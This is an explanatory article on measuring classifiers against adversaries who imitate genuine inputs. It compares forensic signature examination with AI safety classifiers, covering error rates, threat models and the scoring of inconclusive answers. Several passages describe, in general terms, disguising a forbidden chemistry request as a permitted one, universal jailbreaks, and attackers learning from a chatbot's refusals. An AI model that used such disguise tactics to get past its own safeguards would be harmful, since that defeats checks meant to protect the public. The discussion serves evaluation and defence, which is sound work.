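# Evaluating classifiers against adversaries who imitate genuine inputs

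## What makes a test against a forger different from an ordinary accuracy test?

A detector, or classifier, is a person or program that separates genuine or benign inputs from forged or harmful ones. To measure a detector's reliability, researchers usually run it on inputs whose true origin they know and count the mistakes. This count predicts future mistakes fairly well as long as nobody shapes the inputs with the detector in mind. Banks that check signatures and companies that screen what people ask an AI system cannot rely on that condition.

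When a bank receives a cheque with a signature of doubtful origin (the questioned sample), an examiner compares it with signatures that the account holder certainly wrote (the exemplars). If a forger signed the cheque, he has probably seen a genuine signature and practised it. He needs to produce a signature within the account holder's normal variation.

Similarly, someone who wants to know how to purify a restricted chemical might word the question to a chatbot as a school exercise. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the screening that the AI company Anthropic built for such cases. One safety classifier checks the request. Another continually estimates, as the chatbot's answer appears, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off once the estimate passes a set value. The rules behind the classifiers permit explanations of high-school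 chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals, so the user has to make a forbidden request look like a permitted one.

Checking handwriting for forgery and screening chemistry answers for harm both involve an input, a set of acceptable inputs it can resemble, a detector with a cut-off, and a person who gains if the detector errs. But who wrote something is a fact about the past, whereas the harmfulness of a chemistry answer is a judgement on which testers can disagree.

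### Two errors and a threshold

A detector's miss rate is the share of forged or harmful inputs that it accepts, and its detection rate is the share that it flags, so the two add up to 100%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine or benign inputs that it flags. None of these rates depends on how common forgeries are, because each is calculated within only one of these two groups of inputs.

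The threshold is the score above which the detector flags an input. People have thresholds too, though we can't observe them directly. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) had fingerprint examiners rate pairs of prints from 1 (sure different) to 12 (sure same) and treated 7 or more as a verdict of "same". A cutoff of 9 would have changed the error rates but not the examiners' ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones.

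Some invented figures show the trade-off between catching forgeries and wrongly flagging genuine signatures. A program gives each of 100 forged and 200 genuine signatures a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and a bank tries three thresholds for flagging them.

| Threshold | Forgeries flagged | Forgeries accepted (misses) | Genuine flagged (false alarms) | Genuine accepted | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
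|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 | 4 | 50 | 150 | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 180 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 70 | 30 | 4 | 196 | 30% | 2% |

At a threshold of 5, the program misses 10 of 100 forgeries and raises false alarms on 20 of 200 genuine signatures, so both error rates are 10%. Raising the threshold to 7 saves 16 honest customers an awkward phone call but lets 20 more forgeries through. The error rates alone can't determine whether that change is worthwhile, because it depends on what a forged cheque costs the bank.

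The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. The table gives three points on it: 70% detection at 2% false alarms, 90% at 10%, and 96% at 25%. Connecting these points and the plot's bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.95. The AUC is the chance that the program scores a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine signature. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, here 10%.

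Summaries such as the AUC and the equal error rate are useful for comparing detectors but are poor guides to running one. The AUC gives weight to thresholds that no bank would tolerate, such as those that flag a quarter of its customers. When Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) tested spam filters in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, they counted only the area up to a 10% false-alarm rate, because losing a legitimate email does far more harm than letting an advertisement through. *FD-MAD* (2026), which deals with morphed face images, reports the false-alarm rate at fixed miss rates of 1% and 20%. For anyone worried about forgers, such a figure is more useful than an equal error rate.

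### The same words for opposite errors

"Positive" means that the detector found what it was meant to detect, which differs between fields. A spam filter or a safety classifier is meant to detect bad input, so Sharma and colleagues use "false positive" for a harmless request that the system refuses. A program that checks signatures is meant to detect a match, so in *SURDS* (2022), which presents one such program, a false positive is an accepted forgery. Handwriting examiners also look for a match. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) use the term for a wrong conclusion that a known writer produced the questioned text. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, describes it as a judgement that wrongly implicates an innocent person. That description fits when an examiner attributes an anonymous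 threatening letter to the wrong person. But when an examiner wrongly concludes that the account holder signed a forged cheque, the mistake clears the forger and the account holder has to bear the loss.

"Type I" and "Type II" are worse because their meanings depend on which hypothesis the researcher starts from. In statistics, a Type I error is the rejection of a true hypothesis. *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001), a controlled comparison of professionals with laypeople, uses Type I for an accepted forgery, while *Enhancing the Authentication of Bank Cheque Signatures* (2010) uses it for a rejected genuine signature. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), on checking the answers of language models, uses it for a wrongful acceptance. Work on fake irises and faces avoids the problem by using the acronyms APCER and BPCER, which *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) spells out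 as the attack and the bona fide presentation classification error rates.

| Usage | Miss (forged or harmful input accepted) | False alarm (genuine or benign input flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering (Biggio and colleagues) | False negative | False positive |
| Signature-checking programs (*SURDS*) | False positive, false acceptance | False negative, false rejection |
| Handwriting examiners (Hicklin and colleagues) | False positive | False negative |
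| *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* | Type I | Type II |
| *Enhancing the Authentication of Bank Cheque Signatures* | Type 2, false acceptance | Type I, false rejection |
| Fake irises (*Diff-IrisPAD*) | APCER | BPCER |
| Fingerprint comparison (Robson and colleagues) | False alarm | Miss |

The bottom row is the easiest to misread because it uses the same terms with their meanings reversed. Robson and colleagues treat "same source" as the signal. Their experts made 119 "misses" on 515 same-source pairs and 64 "false alarms" on 541 pairs from different people. If a pair from different people stands in for a forgery, the 119 errors become false alarms (a rate of 23%) and the 64 become misses (12%). Below, "miss" and "false alarm" always have the meanings in the column headings.

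### What the forger changes

In an ordinary accuracy test, the tester collects examples, sets some aside, and measures the detector's errors on those. The result predicts future errors only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the collected ones, which Biggio and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. An adversary has good reason to violate this assumption. She looks at what the detector accepts and then chooses her input, so future inputs depend on the detector that the tester has just measured.

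An accuracy test can be hard without testing examiners against forgers. Hicklin and colleagues deliberately made their comparisons hard by including twins and by using laypeople's judgements and a handwriting-matching program to find different writers with similar handwriting. But as far as the researchers knew, the writers wrote naturally, and the instructions told the examiners so. People who happen to write alike do not adjust their handwriting after reading about the examiner's method, as a forger might.

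Biggio and colleagues model the malicious inputs as a mixture of those that the adversary has manipulated and those that she has left alone. If *a* is the manipulated share, it follows that

miss rate = *a* × (miss rate on manipulated inputs) + (1 − *a*) × (miss rate on the rest).

An ordinary test estimates only the detector's miss rate on bad inputs that haven't been manipulated. Suppose that rate is 2%, and the detector misses 40% of manipulated inputs. The overall miss rate is then 5.8% if a tenth of the bad inputs are manipulated and 40% if all of them are, and the adversary decides how many to manipulate.

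One spam experiment shows how much an attack can change a filter's measured performance. The researchers trained eight filters, using two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes, on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. They then simulated a spammer who knew the weight each filter gave each word and could insert innocent words or obscure incriminating ones. Against a filter that adds up word weights, the best attack is to change the words with the largest weights, up to the number of changes allowed. Without the attack, the eight filters performed much alike, and a designer could reasonably have picked any of them. Once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words per message, depending on the filter, all the spam in the test got through.

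The filters' error rate changed because the adversary changed, while the filters stayed the same. A miss rate therefore describes a detector against a particular adversary, and it is incomplete if the adversary isn't named. The same is true of summary figures such as the equal error rate. Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti, in *Biometric Authentication Revisited*, found that one handwriting system's equal error rate rose from 5.5% to 20.6% when trained forgers replaced people who were not trying to imitate anyone.

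Spammers do not alter legitimate mail, so the false-alarm rate from an ordinary test should still apply when they adapt. A sensible evaluation can therefore measure false alarms and robustness on different populations, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does for a newer version of the screening system. It measures refusals on real users' traffic in the first week after deployment, which is a close stand-in for false alarms, though some of those requests may have deserved refusal. For robustness, it counts the serious weaknesses found per thousand queries by red teamers, people whose task is to defeat the safeguard.

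### Describing the adversary

The result depends on the adversary, so a tester has to write a description of the adversary, called a threat model. Biggio and colleagues base theirs on the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by nearly the same criteria.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. A forger may need only one cheque to clear. Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned with "universal" jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. They focus on these because a novice with a long and dangerous chemistry project needs many correct answers and cannot check them himself. A safeguard that lets through one answer in twenty might well stop the novice but fail against an expert who lacks one detail.

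A forger's knowledge can range from nothing to the exact parameters of the detector. For a signature, a photocopy shows the forger the shape, and a recording adds the speed and order of the strokes. A forger's ability depends on both her talent and the limits of the material. Ballard and colleagues assume that a forger at least picks victims whose style comes naturally to her, knows how handwriting systems work, and is willing to spend hours on the task. As for the material, a spammer can rewrite a message only so far before it no longer works as an advertisement, and a disguised chemistry question has to draw an answer that still contains the chemistry.

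The number of attempts a forger gets can matter as much as skill. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A login prompt that locks after a few failures keeps the number of attempts small. Ballard and colleagues point out that an attacker who has stolen the data and can test guesses on their own computer is limited only by time and memory.

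Assuming that attempts are independent makes the detector look more secure than it is, because attackers learn from feedback. Someone who sees the chatbot refuse one wording and answer another learns from every try, so her fiftieth attempt is better than her first. Ballard and colleagues excluded attacks in which the system reveals how close each attempt came, which they considered unrealistic for handwriting. It is much harder to hide whether the system accepted or refused an attempt, since the user has to learn whether the request went through.

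### Kinds of forgery, and how an examiner works

Signature researchers classify forgeries largely by what the forger knows. *Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2015) defines a random forgery as one in which the forger knows nothing about the target and signs in his own way. In a simple forgery, he knows the target's name. In a skilled forgery, he has both the name and the signature, and has often practised imitating it. Testers usually create random forgeries from signatures they already have, by presenting one participant's genuine signature as another's. Nobody is attempting a deception, so a low miss rate on random forgeries is an ordinary accuracy result. The term "skilled" also overstates the forgers' ability, since the people who supply the forgeries in public collections are not experts at it, as Hafemann and colleagues note.

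Pooling random and skilled forgeries biases the equal error rate, according to *A comprehensive study of sparse representation techniques for offline signature verification* (2018), because they are different populations and there are usually far fewer skilled forgeries. *Graph-Based Offline Signature Verification* (2019) avoids this by reporting a separate rate for each type.

Document examiners also distinguish signatures by who is trying to deceive them. A simulated signature is one person's imitation of another's, so it is a skilled forgery in the sense above. A disguised signature comes from its rightful owner, who distorts it in order to deny it later. *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program to Characterize Forensic Handwriting Examiners* (Found and Rogers, 2003) adds the auto-simulation, in which the owner deliberately includes features that suggest a forger's hand. Someone who disguises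 a signature wants the examiner to raise a false alarm by rejecting genuine writing, and the false-alarm rate from natural signatures is no safer a guide against him than the miss rate was for the spam filters. *Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) makes the same distinction for eye scanners, between impostors, who want to match another person's record, and concealers, who want to avoid matching their own.

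An examiner first judges whether the questioned sample and the exemplars are natural writing and whether there is enough of each to compare. The examiner then weighs their similarities against their differences and reports a conclusion on a graded scale, which a colleague verifies in casework. Hicklin and colleagues used a scale with five levels, from "written by" the known writer through "no conclusion" to "not written by" the known writer. About half of their participants normally use nine levels.

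A single scale of authorship handles disguised signatures poorly, because hesitant, unnatural strokes can come from a forger or from an owner who plans to deny the signature. Found and Rogers therefore proposed seven opinions for examiners to choose from, which separate how someone made a signature from who made it. An examiner could report evidence of simulation or disguise without saying who wrote the signature. A bank would probably stop the cheque on that opinion, even though it is inconclusive about authorship.

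## How often do document examiners accept a forged signature?

Researchers can't reliably measure from casework how often examiners accept forged signatures because, as Found and Rogers point out, examiners usually can't confirm that an opinion was right. Researchers rely instead on blind trials, in which the examiners don't know the true origin of the writing. As of 2022, the largest such trial for handwriting was by Hicklin and colleagues. It followed a design that scientific advisers to the US president had recommended in 2016 as the only way to establish how reliable a subjective comparison is.

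The 86 examiners, half of them with at least 16 years' experience, each received up to 100 comparisons over about ten months. Each comparison contained digital images of one questioned sample, usually half a page long, and up to five samples by one known writer. One person had written everything in 78 of the 180 distinct comparison sets, and two people had in the other 102.

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
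|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by the known writer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by the known writer | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Examiners firmly attributed writing to the wrong person in 3.1% of responses (114 of 3,713). The rate rises to 7.9% if the weaker conclusion "probably written by" is included. Examiners were also much more willing to identify a writer than to exclude one.

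Few examiners had an error rate close to the 3.1% average. Eight of the 86 made 61 of the 114 errors, 44 made none, and the highest individual rate was 24%. Examiners had rated most of the comparisons they got wrong "easy" or "very easy", so they were generally unaware of the risk of error. A second opinion would have caught most of the errors. When one examiner wrongly concluded "written by", another examiner looking at the same set did so only 7.9% of the time. Most of the participants' laboratories require such a check, but the trial did not include it.

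Errors were more common when the writers resembled each other. Examiners wrongly concluded "written by" in 8.7% of responses to the ten different-writer sets that came from twins, compared with 2.5% for the other 92 different-writer sets. One pair of twins misled 18 examiners.

The 3.1% figure comes from half-page samples of natural handwriting, which offer far more to compare than a signature does, so it doesn't measure how often examiners accept forged signatures. Imitation could raise or lower the rate. A forger aims for the kind of resemblance that twins have by accident, which should make errors more common. But copying someone's writing tends to slow the pen and leave hesitant strokes that a twin's natural handwriting lacks, which gives the examiner an extra clue. Only trials with actual imitations can show which effect is stronger.

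### Trials with forged signatures

*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* tested professionals and laypeople on the same task. Each participant compared six signatures by one person with six of uncertain origin, without knowing how many of the latter were genuine. The examiners accepted 0.49% of the forgeries and the laypeople 6.47%. The examiners rejected 7.05% of the genuine signatures and the laypeople 26.1%.

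The examiners had lower rates of both errors than the laypeople, so they were better at telling genuine signatures from forged ones, not just stricter. They were also strict, rejecting genuine signatures about 14 times as often as they accepted forged ones. That balance might suit a bank worried about forged cheques, but it would not suit an heir who needs a court to accept a genuine signature on a will.

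In another trial, 17 examiners, three of them trainees, from five government laboratories in Australia and New Zealand judged 150 questioned signatures as genuine, simulated or inconclusive. They were wrong in 3.4% of their opinions, while 13 people with no experience in the field were wrong in 19.3%. The 3.4% combines misses and false alarms, so it isn't a miss rate. But the examiners gave more correct opinions on the simulated signatures and abstained more on the genuine ones, which suggests that they, too, were more inclined to doubt a genuine signature than to accept a forged one.

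Found and Rogers ran a larger test. One person supplied the genuine signatures, and two academics who had been forgers in earlier studies each received nine of them. Every day for a week, each forger practised 15 times and then made 12 freehand copies. The researchers put all 168 copies into the test rather than choosing the best. They added 50 genuine signatures and 42 that the owner had written with the aim of denying them later. Twenty examiners compared these 260 signatures with 21 exemplars.

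Only two of the 3,360 opinions on forged signatures accepted a forgery as genuine. Examiners could submit joint answers, and the 20 examiners returned only ten booklets. Both errors came from one booklet, in which two colleagues had agreed on the same wrong answer. Because of the joint answers, the study provides much less independent evidence than 3,360 separate opinions would. It has ten sets of answers about one person's signature and the work of two forgers.

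In the remaining 3,358 opinions, the examiners always abstained on authorship, although they could have concluded that someone else had signed. Researchers dispute how to score such abstentions, but here they did not amount to acceptance, because the examiners reported evidence of simulation or disguise in 95.6% of the opinions on forgeries. They also accepted genuine signatures 988 out of 1,000 times and never called one forged, so they were not simply suspecting every signature.

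Examiners did much worse in *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures* (Merlino, Dahir and colleagues, 2020). The study showed 85 examiners 20 questioned signatures on a computer screen, each with six exemplars, and tracked their eye movements. The examiners accepted 70 of 935 forgeries (7.5%) and rejected 125 of 763 genuine signatures (16.4%). These counts give ten more correct answers than the paper's other tallies, so one of the two rates may be about a percentage point too low.

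| Study | Who judged | Exemplars | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* | Examiners | 6 | 0.49% | 7.05% |
| *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* | Laypeople | 6 | 6.47% | 26.1% |
| Found and Rogers | 20 examiners | 21 | 0.06% | 0% |
| Merlino and colleagues | 85 examiners | 6 | 7.5% | 16.4% |

Professionals accepted between about one forgery in 1,700 and one in 13. The examiners in the last row accepted forgeries slightly more often than the laypeople in the second row.

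*How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, by Scurich, Angel and colleagues, also reports performance well short of the best results. Forty-five examiners from nine countries judged nine comparisons online. Sensitivity (the true-positive rate) was 65% for signatures of low complexity and 79% for those of medium and high complexity. Specificity (the true-negative rate) was 73% for low, 95% for medium and 83% for high complexity. The researchers do not specify in their summary whether a "positive" is a forged or a genuine signature, so these figures cannot go into the table as misses and false alarms. Either way, examiners misjudged 35% of one class and 27% of the other when the signatures were of low complexity.

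Only nine comparisons covered three levels of complexity and three kinds of signature (genuine, disguised and simulated), so one unusual specimen could change a rate considerably. Scurich and colleagues warn that they did not set out to estimate error rates in forensic practice, where the signatures and working conditions may differ.

### Noticing that a signature is unnatural

The examiners in Found and Rogers's trial could see that a signature was unnatural but wouldn't say who had written it. In *Forensic handwriting examiners' opinions on the process of production*, Bird, Found and colleagues (2010) report the same pattern across large blind trials, where examiners who abstained on the authorship of a forgery had usually noticed that something was wrong with it. They gave 4,368 inconclusive opinions on the authorship of simulated signatures. In 3,838 of these cases (87.9%) they correctly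 recognised disguise or simulation, and in only 37 (0.85%) did they take the signature for natural writing.

Examiners had more trouble with disguised signatures. They recognised the unnatural writing in 57.0% of 1,241 inconclusive opinions and overlooked it in 7.3%. In 167 (69.3%) of the 241 opinions that got the authorship wrong, the examiner noticed the unnatural writing but attributed it to another person, which is what someone disguising a signature wants. Bird and colleagues conclude that examiners can usefully stop at reporting disguise or simulation, as Found and Rogers's scale allows. Doing so loses little against forgers and avoids a harmful error when owners plan to deny their signatures.

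It is unclear how well examiners recognise disguised signatures. Scurich and colleagues report a sensitivity of only 11%, whatever the signature's complexity. In Found and Rogers's study, only 2 of 420 opinions identified the disguise, but 372 correctly attributed the signature to its owner and none attributed it to anybody else. The owner had probably changed the signature too little for anyone to notice, which would be the owner's failure rather than the examiners'. A low rate of spotting disguise is a problem only if the disguise also leads examiners to the wrong writer.

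Dyer, Found and Rogers (2008) tested eight examiners and 12 laypeople in *Insight Into Forensic Document Examiner Expertise*. They reached a more favourable conclusion, that under controlled conditions qualified examiners could correctly tell forged signatures from ones their owner had disguised. However, all the signatures related to one person, and telling forgery from disguise is a narrower task than noticing disguise when a signature may well be natural.

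The evidence on longer texts is also mixed. *Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners* (2015) tested 19 examiners and 26 laypeople. Each package they received held six documents by one writer and two questioned documents, each written either by that writer or by an imitator. The examiners made fewer errors than the laypeople and never called a genuine document a simulation. The statistically significant difference it reports is for documents without simulations, so the study is firmer evidence about false alarms than about misses.

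Bird, Stoel and colleagues (2011) set examiners a harder task in *Skill Characteristics of Forensic Handwriting Examiners Associated with Simulated Handwritten Text*, using 100 pairs of samples. The questioned sample in each pair was either disguised writing by the comparison writer or another person's imitation of that writer's handwriting. Examiners gave many wrong and inconclusive answers on the imitations, and the researchers concluded that the features the examiners relied on were not effective. One likely reason is that every questioned sample was written unnaturally. Hesitation is a good clue for telling forgery from ordinary writing, but a much weaker one for telling it from a writer's own disguised handwriting.

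### Experts against laypeople

*A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination* (Crot and Marquis, 2024) averages the results of the published studies. For signatures, the mean error rate was 2.50% for experts and 19.55% for laypeople. Expert rates ranged from 0% to 4.86%, and lay rates from 10.68% to 28%. For longer handwritten texts, the mean was 2.84% for experts and 21.40% for laypeople.

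The 2.50% is an overall error rate and should not be used as a miss rate. The table shows that in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, examiners accepted forgeries at a rate far below 2.50% and rejected genuine signatures at a rate far above it. The examiners tested by Merlino, Dahir and colleagues were wrong in about 12% of their decisions, well outside the range that Crot and Marquis give, so the pooled figure fits some test conditions better than others.

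Experts' advantage can also be much smaller. *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures* (Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues, 2019), the project's final report, covers several ways of presenting signatures. Overall, examiners were right in 78.5% of their decisions and laypeople in 68.2%. When four questioned signatures appeared one after another, examiners were right in 71.2% and laypeople in 71.1%. The lay group had only 28 people, though the researchers had hoped for 80.

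Effort may explain part of the difference. Examiners spent about three times as long as laypeople looking at the signatures in every format. The laypeople, recruited through an employment agency, had less reason than the professionals to care about the result. But money doesn't seem to close the gap. *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* paid laypeople under three incentive schemes and found no significant difference between the groups.

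In the trial with 17 examiners, skill varied widely but was not significantly related to years of practice. Merlino (2014), in *Validity, Reliability, Accuracy, and Bias in Forensic Signature Identification*, found no significant relationship between accuracy and the number of professional certifications an examiner held. Hicklin and colleagues did find a link with training. They compared the 63 examiners who had at least two years of supervised training, and had not testified before completing it, with the other 23. The less trained group gave firm conclusions in 60% of responses, against 35% for the better trained, and so gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. The five examiners with the highest rates of wrong "written by" conclusions were all in the less trained group.

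Since examiners differ this much, a court would learn more from an examiner's own results than from the profession's average. Found and Rogers designed their programme partly for this purpose, and participants receive a certificate of their correct, error and inconclusive rates that they can show to a court. The certificate's value depends on the quality of the forgeries in the tests. NIST has recommended more research on error rates in handwriting examination so that juries can take possible mistakes into account, and has advised experts not to testify in absolute terms.

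### Why the rates differ so much

One difference between the trials is whether examiners could decline to answer. Merlino and her colleagues asked for a verdict of genuine or simulated every time, then let examiners rate the strength of their opinion, with "inconclusive" as the weakest rating. Across the whole project, examiners gave that rating to 552 of their 4,747 verdicts, and the researchers scored those 552 as right or wrong like the rest. In casework, an examiner would presumably have given no opinion on those signatures.

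Forced answers cannot explain all of the examiners' 1,022 errors, though. Even if all 552 inconclusive verdicts were errors, the assumption most favorable to the examiners, 470 errors would remain among the 4,195 verdicts in which they expressed at least some confidence. That is an error rate of 11%, more than twice the highest expert rate for signatures in Crot and Marquis's review.

Examiners also abstained at very different rates across the studies that Crot and Marquis reviewed, perhaps because some studies gave them more freedom to do so. Experts gave inconclusive answers 22% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, while laypeople did so 8% of the time. The experts' error rate must therefore be low partly because they left hard cases undecided, which is often the right thing to do in casework.

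Examiners' accuracy also depends on the signature's complexity, which researchers measure by counting the places where the pen turns, crosses an earlier line or goes back over it. A complex signature gives a forger more to get wrong. The examiners tested by Merlino and colleagues were right about 95.2% of high-complexity signatures but only 80.7% of low-complexity ones. Results from the trial with 17 examiners were in the same direction. Scurich and colleagues also found that the simplest signatures were the hardest to judge. Professionals did no better than novices on those, although specificity was highest at medium complexity. Examiners will therefore look worse in a trial with many simple signatures than in one with a single elaborate signature, like Found and Rogers's.

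Examiners who judge complexity by eye are not fully consistent. Stern, Angel and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the complexity of handwritten signatures*, estimated a correlation of 0.67 between the scores that the same examiner gave on two occasions, and a slightly lower one between examiners. The signatures described as "complex" in one study may therefore be rather different from those described that way in another.

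Exemplars show the examiner how much a person's signature naturally varies. Found and Rogers provided 21, and most of the other trials provided far fewer. In one part of their project, Merlino and her colleagues showed examiners a questioned signature alone, then added exemplars one at a time. Examiners changed their verdict in 28% of cases after the first exemplar, 34% after the second, 11% after the third and 3% or less after each later one. Their opinions had mostly settled by the third or fourth exemplar, though they could still have been wrong. Hicklin and colleagues found some direct evidence that more material helps. In one comparison, when the same person had written both samples, examiners given five pages of known writing instead of one made more correct attributions and abstained less often.

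Examiners were right in 94.8% of cases when they saw the exemplars before the comparison, but in only 81.0% when they saw the questioned signature first. Standard training recommends starting with the questioned signature, so a trial that follows that advice could produce more errors than one that doesn't.

Viewing signatures on a computer screen may also have contributed to the errors. In an earlier project at Kentucky State University, examiners looked at about 120 questioned signatures on a screen without microscopes or other tools. In one part of the experiment, they saw each signature for only a second. Their accuracy was about 70%, and Merlino predicted that it would rise considerably if they could examine originals with their usual equipment. That seems plausible, since a scan can hide how hard the pen pressed or where it paused.

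*Online Proficiency Testing for Signature Comparison by Forensic Document Examiners and Non-Examiners* (Holmes, Ostrum and Barton, 2011) found no significant difference between examiners who took a signature test online and others who had taken a paper version. Both versions used signatures from the same writer and the same forgers. The online test had 14 exemplars, 8 genuine signatures and 42 simulated ones, and the 32 examiners who took it did better than 32 non-examiners. Working on a screen is therefore unlikely to explain the high error rates in the Merlino project on its own. Simple signatures, compulsory verdicts and few exemplars are more likely explanations, although no trial has varied all of these together.

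All these examiners also knew they were being tested, and most had volunteered. Merlino and her colleagues recruited at professional meetings and accepted people in the order they came forward. Hicklin and colleagues advertised at conferences and approached laboratory managers. Examiners who doubt their ability have good reason to stay away, so volunteers may well be better than the profession as a whole. But examiners in most trials lacked things they have in casework, such as the chance to ask for more exemplars or consult a colleague, which would bias the results the other way. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

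Competent examiners seem likely to accept fewer than 1% of forged signatures when they have original documents, many genuine examples of a reasonably complex signature, and the option to abstain, and when the forgers have practiced for about a week. Without several of these conditions, a rate of 7% or 8% is plausible. Neither figure is based on forgeries assembled on a computer.

*Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)* tested whether people could tell their own genuine signatures from ones constructed digitally from scans. Participants were right only 57.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. Having a genuine signature on paper for comparison helped only half of them. Examiners might do much better than these laypeople. But examiners in the trials above relied heavily on noticing that a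 signature was unnatural, and one built from a scan of genuine writing need not contain the hesitant strokes of someone copying an unfamiliar shape.

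## What counts as an error when examiners abstain and scorers make mistakes?

An examiner's error rate depends partly on how researchers score hedged and inconclusive answers. In a letter about the large handwriting trial, Kukucka recalculated its rate of wrong attributions in three steps, raising it from 3.1% to 9.1%. The trial's researchers disputed all three steps in *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022).

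### Four error rates from one trial

The published rate divides the 114 firm conclusions that named the wrong writer by all 3,713 answers on different-writer sets, including 547 answers of "no conclusion". Kukucka argues that keeping these abstentions in the denominator amounts to counting them as correct. Without them, the rate is 114 out of 3,166, or 3.6%. Hicklin and colleagues reply that they don't count abstentions as correct conclusions and that they had already reported the 3.6% rate.

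Kukucka then adds 147 wrong answers of "probably written by", which brings the rate to 261 out of 3,166, or 8.2%. He argues that jurors respond to a qualified conclusion as they do to a firm one, so both do the same harm when they are wrong. Hicklin and colleagues reply that the studies he cites don't show this, and that examiners use the two levels to convey different strengths of evidence. They also correct his figure to 9.3%. The percentages in their original paper support the correction, since 4.8% of 3,713 answers is about 180, not 147.

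Counting only firm conclusions as errors can miss many wrong answers. In Hicklin and colleagues' trial, the examiner with the highest rate of wrong "probably written by" answers had an error rate of 0%, having never firmly named the wrong writer. About half of the participants made no firm wrong attribution, but when Kukucka includes qualified ones, he finds errors by 57 of the 64 examiners who judged at least 40 different-writer sets. But counting qualified and firm errors equally gives examiners no credit for admitting doubt. To compare examiners, the researchers tried giving a qualified wrong answer half the weight of a firm one, which they call a simple assumption. Applied to the whole trial, this weighting would give an error rate of 5.5%.

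Kukucka's last step keeps only the examiners who finished every set, because he believes that the others declined some comparisons. The examiners who finished made 217 wrong attributions in 2,388 opinions, or 9.1%. Hicklin and colleagues answer that participants couldn't choose which comparisons to complete, and that the order of the sets kept the difficulty representative even for someone who stopped halfway. This step seems to matter little, because the rate for all examiners is 9.3% with the corrected count, but the difference could change if the 217 is also an undercount.

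| Rate | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 114 / 3,713 | How often examiners firmly attribute another person's writing to the known writer |
| 3.6% | 114 / 3,166 | The same, when they give any opinion |
| 8.2% (corrected: 9.3%) | 261 / 3,166 | How often an opinion of either strength points to the wrong person |
| 9.1% | 217 / 2,388 | The same, for examiners who finished every set |

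A laboratory that wants to know how many firm misidentifications to expect from 1,000 different-writer comparisons should use the 3.1% figure. A defence lawyer who expects jurors to hear "probably" as "yes" has reason to use the 9.3% figure. Kukucka also doubts that second opinions would catch as many errors in practice as the trial suggests, because few laboratories have a colleague check every conclusion without knowing the first examiner's answer.

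### Can an inconclusive answer be wrong?

In 2020, Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued that some inconclusive answers are errors, and that researchers who never count them make examiners look more accurate than they are. *Continued confusion about inconclusives and error rates* (Scurich and Dror, 2020) cites a study in which examiners judged whether cartridge cases came from the same gun. The rate of wrong identifications was 1.0% with inconclusive answers in the denominator and 1.5% without them. The error rate rises to 35% if every inconclusive answer counts as an error.

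Dror and Scurich propose that researchers also classify each item of evidence by whether it contains enough information for a firm answer, as judged by a panel of independent experts or the majority of participants. If dozens of vehicles have run over a cartridge case, it may have no usable marks left. "Inconclusive" is then the only correct answer, and an examiner who names the right gun was lucky. If the marks are clear, an examiner who abstains has made an error.

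In their commentary on the proposal, Weller and Morris (2020) object that researchers know whether two items share a source, but have no independent way of knowing whether the evidence is sufficient. A vote among examiners measures agreement, not accuracy. They describe a same-source comparison on which 10 examiners made an identification and 16 abstained. If the majority vote determines the correct answer, the 10 examiners who correctly identified the source are counted as wrong. Scurich and Dror reply that if an identification is justified, the examiners who abstained must have made a mistake.

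Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, argue that an examiner who abstains asserts nothing about the source, and therefore nothing false. On their view, an examiner who always abstained would make no errors, but would be useless and soon lose all clients. They share the concern that examiners might abstain more often in tests than in casework, in which case the tests would understate the error rate for the opinions courts hear.

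Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, distinguish a correct answer from an appropriate one, which is an answer the examiner reached by following the rules of the method. An abstention can't be correct or incorrect, but it can be inappropriate. This seems the best way to settle the dispute, because a laboratory could then criticise an examiner for abstaining on a clear signature without calling the abstention a false statement. This distinction requires a method with explicit rules, though, and Hicklin and colleagues acknowledge that handwriting examiners have no precise criteria for how much information is enough.

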